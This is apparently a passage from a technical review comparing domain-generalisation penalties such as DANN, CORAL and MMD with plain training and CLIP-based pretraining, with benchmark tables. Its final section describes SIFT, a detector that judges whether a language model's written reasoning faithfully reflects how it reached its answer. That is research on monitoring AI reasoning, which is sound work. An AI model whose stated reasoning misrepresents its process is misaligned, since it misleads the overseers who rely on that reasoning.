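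Changing the network worked better than adding a domain penalty. Dynamic Domain Generalization (DDG), which builds some of the network's filters separately for each input, raised average accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points without any such penalty. Combined with ERM++, it reached 70.5%, 2.9 points above plain training. CORAL doesn't appear in any of the ten best combinations for either set of tests. With DDG, FIXED, which includes an adversarial domain classifier and two other components, reached 69.4%, compared with 69.1% for plain training.

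Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025) reported more favourable results for CORAL in *HAROOD*. They trained 88,320 networks on six sensor datasets and tested them on people, body positions, datasets and recording times not seen in training. No method was best in every setting. CORAL was best for new people on one dataset, and plain training was best for new body positions. Lu and colleagues name CORAL as one of three reasonable choices for someone unsure which method to use. With a convolutional network, plain training ranked only 11th of 16 methods.

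Ranks can exaggerate small differences, but Lu and colleagues also give some accuracies, for a task that identifies hand gestures from muscle signals recorded at other times. They varied how many measurements the network received at once:

| Measurements per input | Plain training | CORAL | MMD | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.4% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| 200 | 72.8% | 74.7% | 74.1% | 73.0% |
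| 500 | 75.6% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 73.9% |

CORAL is ahead of plain training in all three rows, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, while DANN is about two points behind in two of them. The figures come from one dataset and have no error bars. Lu and colleagues suggest that alignment methods such as CORAL work best with small networks and little data. This would fit earlier image results, where Sicilia and colleagues found DANN two points better than plain training on PACS with ResNet-18, and DomainBed found it two points worse with ResNet-50. However, Sicilia and colleagues also added an entropy loss to DANN, so network size isn't the only difference.

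*PINSIGHT* (Kortz, Paar and colleagues, 2026) compares the same Wi-Fi sensing model trained with DANN, with MMD, with a contrastive objective and without any domain objective. DANN and the contrastive objective did about as well as no domain objective, and MMD did worst. Kortz and colleagues suggest that their varied training data produced some generalisation by itself.

### A case of missing features

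*MASH-Bench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) classifies past mass shootings from four US databases by severity, training on three databases and testing on the fourth. The results appear to favour DANN over CORAL, but both methods used unlabelled data from the test database, so the comparison concerns domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation. The hardest database to test on was the Gun Violence Archive, whose public records lack five of the features for every incident.

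The baseline and CORAL found none of the most severe incidents in that archive, while DANN found 28% of them on average. CORAL also found far fewer than the baseline in the other three databases. DANN retained some signal, but very little, since only 0.19% of the incidents it flagged belonged to the most severe class. Flagging every incident would have given 0.03% or 0.18%, depending on how the class is defined. The comparison is also confounded, because DANN trained a neural network, while CORAL prepared the data for XGBoost, which uses decision trees.

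When Sharma and Sharma deleted the same five features from the other databases, the baseline stopped finding severe incidents there too. The main problem was probably missing information, which aligning the remaining features cannot restore.

### Is poor tuning hiding the gains?

Defenders of these methods can say that benchmark authors tune other people's methods badly, and there are examples of this. When Lu and colleagues tested MLDG, an established method, it scored about 25% on the gesture task, where guessing among six classes would give 17%. They suspect that their limited search missed good settings. In DomainBed, RSC scored 85.2% on PACS, although its inventors had reported 87.8%. Even selection with test labels only raised the score to 86.2%, so either the reimplementation was weaker than the original or the original figure was too favourable.

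Poor checkpoint selection is a separate and large problem. For their most complex combinations tested on new datasets, Napoli and Borin estimate that choosing checkpoints on the training domains recovers only 53% of the gain available from choosing them on test data. On new body positions, they estimate that it recovers 26%.

In DomainBed, plain training gains at least as much as CORAL and DANN when models are selected with test labels, which is evidence against the idea that poor selection specifically hides the benefits of domain penalties. On the five datasets of photographs and drawings, selection with test labels shrinks CORAL's lead over plain training from 1.3 to 0.6 points and increases DANN's deficit from 0.7 to 1.2. The exception is VLCS, where DANN reaches 79.7% and conditional DANN 79.9%, compared with 77.6% for plain training. This is the best result for adversarial training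 in DomainBed, but obtaining it this way requires test labels.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most methods can match plain training because some settings, such as a penalty weight near zero, make them behave like it. When DANN ties with plain training, the selected networks may therefore have been trained with hardly any penalty. The tie shows that the search over settings could avoid harm, but not that removing domain information is harmless.

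### Are the datasets unsuitable?

The objection to the datasets is stronger. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examine accuracy on the line, a pattern in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on the unseen domain. If shortcuts did serious harm in the unseen domain, a model that used them more would do better on familiar data but worse on new data, so the pattern should not hold. The researchers derive conditions under which a benchmark can reveal reliance on shortcuts, and find that most popular benchmarks still show the pattern. On such data, shortcuts do little harm to a plainly trained model, so a method that removes them has little room to improve on plain training.

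The tendency of models with higher accuracy on familiar data to also do better on unfamiliar data may be partly a product of averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of common benchmarks for examples on which this tendency reverses. They found coherent groups, sometimes more than half of the test set. A benchmark can therefore contain harmful shortcuts that its average accuracy hides. Their result doesn't show whether DANN or CORAL would do better than plain training on these groups, but this would be easy to test with existing networks.

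*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed for using pretrained networks and testing on one domain at a time. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on many photographs, so the photographs in PACS are hardly an unseen domain, and plain training classifies 97.2% of them correctly. This leaves little room for a penalty to improve accuracy, but it doesn't explain why DANN does worse than plain training on sketches.

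The penalties studied here can help only if a dataset contains a harmful shortcut that the penalty can detect, so better datasets would not necessarily help them. Wang, He and Cui's corner mark was both harmful and detectable. Colored MNIST also has a harmful shortcut, but penalties on pooled features cannot detect it, and DANN and CORAL stayed within a point of plain training on that dataset even with test labels. The penalties also gained little on most of Tan and colleagues' text datasets, although the link between source and label reversed in all of them.

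## Domain penalties on large pretrained models

Most image networks in the controlled comparisons started from ImageNet pretraining. Many current classifiers start instead from models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. The best known of these models is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors, and training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can then perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without further training, by choosing the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", has the vector closest to the image's.

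Changing the pretraining makes far more difference than adding a domain penalty. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, compare linear classifiers trained on frozen features from one vision transformer design, ViT-B/16, with two kinds of pretraining. The accuracies on unseen domains were:

| Dataset | ImageNet features | CLIP features | CLIP, zero-shot |
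|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 79.5% | 83.4% | 82.4% |
| PACS | 81.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Office-Home | 82.8% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Terra Incognita | 42.2% | 57.3% | 34.4% |
| DomainNet | 50.5% | 58.2% | 49.7% |
| Average | 67.3% | 75.7% | 69.0% |

The average gain of 8.4 points is more than six times CORAL's lead over plain training on the same five datasets in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed results.

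### Sketches in the pretraining data

Web collections contain many paintings, cartoons and sketches, often with captions that name what they show, so the drawn domains of PACS and DomainNet are hardly new to a model like CLIP.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters by training CLIP models from scratch without such images. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images. After labelling 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous cases, they trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted into each group would belong there, and obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned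 the test sets, several of which mixed the two. Three training sets of 57 million images gave these accuracies on the cleaned tests:

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on them, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs alone did not close the gap. Some ability carried over from photographs, since 17.8% accuracy on renditions is far above chance with hundreds of classes.

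An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that this test was too weak, because at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as sketches. A model can benefit from training on millions of other sketches even if it has never seen the ones in the test.

This contamination helps someone who only wants to classify sketches, but it makes 97% accuracy on PACS unreliable evidence that the same model will cope with a laboratory dye that is rare on the web.

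### Images that pretraining handles badly

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, keep the pretrained model and divide the test images instead. Before any training on the benchmark, they compute the cosine similarity between each image's vector and the vector of its correct class description. They discard images below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often contains the class name as text. They call the remaining images well aligned if the similarity is above 0.21.

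The table gives averages over five DomainBed datasets for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the network close to its pretrained weights and uses CLIP's text vectors in its loss.

| Method | Original test sets | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Plain training | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
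| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. The network trained on labelled data from the test domain also loses 15.2 points, so more than half of CLIPood's drop would probably remain even with such data. Poorly aligned images are therefore harder in general, and Teterwak and colleagues find that the labelled object tends to be smaller in them. Similarity to the closest LAION image predicted accuracy only weakly, so poor alignment does not mean that similar images were missing from pretraining.

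CORAL scores half a point lower than plain training overall and 1.2 points lower on the poorly aligned images, where learning from the training domains should help most. Both methods score below the zero-shot model they started from. Fine-tuning has overwritten useful features, and CORAL doesn't prevent this because it compares the training domains only with one another. MIRO, which penalises departures from the pretrained features, reached 75.0%, and averaging the network's weights during training reached 73.6%. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's inventors recommended, so more tuning might have helped CORAL.

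*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends starting from a model pretrained without labels, or not pretrained at all, and testing each trained model on several unseen domains. On Office-Home, a linear classifier on frozen ImageNet features reached 67.9%, compared with 65.5% when the whole ResNet-50 was trained, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from ImageNet pretraining and not from the training domains. With MoCo-v2, which pretrains on images without labels, the linear classifier reached 43.4% and the fully trained network 57.3%. Testing on several domains makes it harder to tune a method to one of them. On one half of NICO++, a dataset of objects in six contexts such as grass and water, tuning with test labels added 1.26 points with one test domain and 0.72 with three.

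The new rankings include CORAL and MMD but not DANN. Averaged over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++, the accuracies were:

| Pretraining and network | Plain training | CORAL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, ResNet-50 | 69.6% | 70.9% | 65.8% |
| Without labels, ResNet-50 | 65.7% | 67.8% | 65.9% |
| Without labels, ViT-B/16 | 71.8% | 71.9% | 67.0% |

CORAL's lead over plain training is largest in the row where plain training does worst, and it disappears with the transformer. This fits the idea that alignment helps less when the features are already better, but three rows are too few to establish it, especially since they also differ in architecture.

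### A domain bottleneck for CLIP

The results for CORAL come from networks in which every layer was trained. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022, *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*) instead froze CLIP and trained a small network on top of it with a domain penalty.

Their penalty comes from a theorem about which features let a classifier trained on one domain do as well as possible on another. They assume unlimited data, the same best prediction for a given input in every domain, and the same set of best predictions in each domain. Under these assumptions, the features must allow one classifier to be optimal in all domains, and the same feature values must be possible in each domain. The values need not be equally frequent across domains, so the second condition, unlike marginal invariance, allows perfect classification when tumour rates differ between hospitals.

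Checking either condition requires knowledge of the test domain. Ruan and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, for every test domain on which learned features beat a constant output, there are many on which they do worse. In an experiment on PACS, they trained features with their penalty and then fitted deliberately unfavourable classifiers. When the features had been trained on all four domains, the average log-likelihood on test images was −0.8, which corresponds to a typical probability of 45% for the correct class. Leaving the test domain out of feature training lowered the log-likelihood to −4.2, or a probability of 1.5%.

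The penalty, called the contrastive adversarial domain bottleneck (CAD), aims to reduce the mutual information between features and domain, as DANN does. With DANN, a high domain loss may only mean that the domain classifier is weak. CAD predicts the domain from the other examples in the batch, much like the local domain classifier of Zhu and colleagues. For an example with features $z$ from domain $d$, the penalty is

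$$-\log\frac{\sum_{j:\,d_j\neq d}\exp(z_j^\top z)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j^\top z)}.$$

The penalty is the negative log of the share of similarity that falls on examples from other domains. If patches from the same hospital account for 70% of the similarity, the penalty is $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$. If three hospitals are equally represented and patches do not cluster by hospital, it is $-\log(2/3)=0.41$. The penalty does not require training a second network. For labelled data, Ruan and colleagues use a version that compares domains within each class.

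Their test with CLIP's ResNet-50 separates the effect of the penalty from that of the added network:

| Dataset | CLIP alone | Added network, no penalty | Added network, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 81.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| PACS | 90.3% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Office-Home | 70.6% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Terra Incognita | 29.6% | 36.4% | 36.2% |
| DomainNet | 47.7% | 46.8% | 48.8% |

The penalty adds one point on average. The gains on Office-Home and DomainNet are more than five standard errors, so a domain penalty can improve CLIP features. However, Ruan and colleagues used test labels to choose the settings.

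The penalty also couldn't make up for unsuitable pretraining. With the penalty, DINO, a model trained on images without captions, reached only 76.1% on PACS and 33.6% on DomainNet. On Terra Incognita, an ordinary ImageNet network with all layers trained reached 53.0%, far above either CLIP model that Ruan and colleagues tested. They suggest that CLIP's training data contained few camera-trap images. But Lyou and colleagues reached 57.3% using CLIP with a different image encoder, so the shortage of such images may not be the whole explanation.

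### Recent baselines, including video and sound

DANN, CORAL and MMD still appear as baselines in new papers, often on older networks. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) tested them with an ImageNet ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, which places birds against land or water backgrounds. On the worst combination of bird and background, plain training reached 23.7% accuracy, and training with each of the three penalties reached about 85%. Different sampling probably explains most of this gap. Plain training used random batches, while training with the penalties drew evenly from environments with different mixes of bird and background. IRM, which has a very different penalty, also reached 84.4% with the even sampling. On the harder of two tests from Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog images, plain training scored 77.4% and the three penalties scored between 76.6% and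 76.8%.

Two benchmarks from 2026, both called MMDG-Bench, combine several kinds of input, such as video, sound and optical flow (the motion between frames). Their networks are pretrained, but mostly not on image-caption pairs. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMDG-Bench*, add MMD to an otherwise identical model, either before or after it combines the inputs. The table gives accuracy for recognising actions with transformers, and error for detecting faked faces from colour, depth and infrared images:

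| Task | MMD before combining: without → with | MMD after combining: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, accuracy | 75.8% → 76.7% | 79.9% → 80.3% |
| Actions in three kitchens, accuracy | 66.4% → 66.9% | 65.2% → 65.7% |
| Faked faces, error | 18.7% → 22.5% | 19.1% → 14.4% |

The gains for actions are all below one point. For faces, the same penalty helps substantially in one position and hurts in the other. Zhan and colleagues suggest combining inputs before aligning them when their relationship changes across domains, as it does for the faces, because aligning each input separately can then match the wrong things. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three datasets.

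They also conclude that domain generalisation methods are "key" to the improvement, which overstates their results. In the kitchens, their model without a domain penalty already beat the best earlier method by 2.9 points, and MMD added only 0.5. With older convolutional networks, they list MMD as the best method for the human, animal and cartoon domains, at 72.1%, but the three accuracies average 71.1%, below the 71.8% for the same model without MMD.

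*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports more favourable results for adversarial training. It includes JAT, which applies gradient reversal to each input's features and to the combined features. JAT's average accuracy beat plain training in all ten comparisons with several training domains, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. However, JAT was never the best method, and the benchmark doesn't test JAT's parts separately. The larger gains were on the kitchen data, where the domains differ mainly in their surroundings.

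### Class descriptions as fixed targets

CORAL and DANN define what to keep by what the training domains share. Lyou and colleagues define it by the names of the classes. They take the vector $t_k$ that a frozen CLIP text encoder gives to "a photo of a [class]", and train an image network so that every image of class $k$ lands near $t_k$, whatever its domain. If $\bar z_k$ is the mean of the class's feature vectors in a batch with $K$ classes, and each vector has length 1, the loss is

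$$L_{\text{sem}}-\frac{0.1}{K}\sum_k\cos(t_k,\bar z_k)-\frac1K\sum_k\|\bar z_k\|.$$

$L_{\text{sem}}$ is the usual label loss, with similarity to the text vectors as the classifier's output. The middle term points each class mean towards its description. The last term favours compact classes, because a mean of unit vectors has length 1 only if they are identical, while two at right angles have a mean of length 0.71.

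The method needs no domain labels. Its aim is to reduce $I(Z;X\mid Y)$, the information that features keep about the image beyond its class. Since the domain affects the features only through the image,

$$I(Z;D\mid Y)\le I(Z;X\mid Y),$$

so reaching zero would also give class-conditional invariance in the training domains. The price is that the features lose all other variation within a class as well.

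With CLIP's ViT-B/16, the method averaged 86.3% on the five datasets, compared with 79.2% for the best earlier method and 75.7% for the linear classifier. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, it reached 75.4%, compared with 68.3% for the best earlier methods. The main comparison omits DANN, CORAL and MMD, so it doesn't directly measure the gain over domain penalties. A rough comparison is possible through CLIPood, which averaged 78.6% here and 78.1% in the tests by Teterwak and colleagues, where CORAL scored 65.0%. This implies a gap of about 21 points between the method and CORAL, which can't be attributed to text targets alone because plain training was almost as far behind.

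The results are surprisingly high. On DomainNet, the method scored 75.8% without data from the test domain, while the network that Teterwak and colleagues trained on all domains, including the test one, scored 70.4%. The two started from different CLIP weights, but training without the test domain would normally be expected to give a lower score, so an independent rerun is worthwhile.

Experiments with other targets suggest that, when there are few classes, having a fixed target matters as much as what the target means. On Office-Home, with a ResNet-50, random vectors gave 76.6% and text vectors gave 79.0%. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, random vectors gave 36.4% and text vectors gave 58.3%. Random vectors act somewhat like the fixed prior in MMD-AAE, except that each class has its own target.

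A class description gives the image features a target but doesn't determine which part of the image the network uses to reach it. On Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a network could move images towards the right targets by relying on colour. Text targets therefore don't remove the need for training data in which the shortcut fails.

### A language-model example

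*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo et al., 2026) applies domain-adversarial training to the internal vectors of language models. It trains a detector to predict whether a model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The prediction should stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the reasoning, so the training uses both a DANN penalty and an IRM penalty.

Removing only the DANN penalty raised the rate of changed verdicts from 0.10 to 0.18. It also lowered the AUC for language models absent from training from 0.65 to 0.62 (guessing gives 0.5). Removing IRM had a slightly larger effect, giving a rate of 0.21 and an AUC of 0.61. The adversarial term thus made the detector's verdicts more consistent but barely improved its performance on new models. These figures have no error bars.

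Averaging several runs of a simpler detector, with no domain penalty, may also provide much of the consistency. This approach scored 0.71 on a combined measure of stable and useful verdicts, compared with 0.72 for the full detector, which declined to judge 51% of cases. Mohammad and colleagues conclude that random variation between training runs causes over 80% of detectors' instability, but their breakdown supports this for only one of six detectors. For the other five, the share is 27% to 30%, so changes to the text cause more of the instability.
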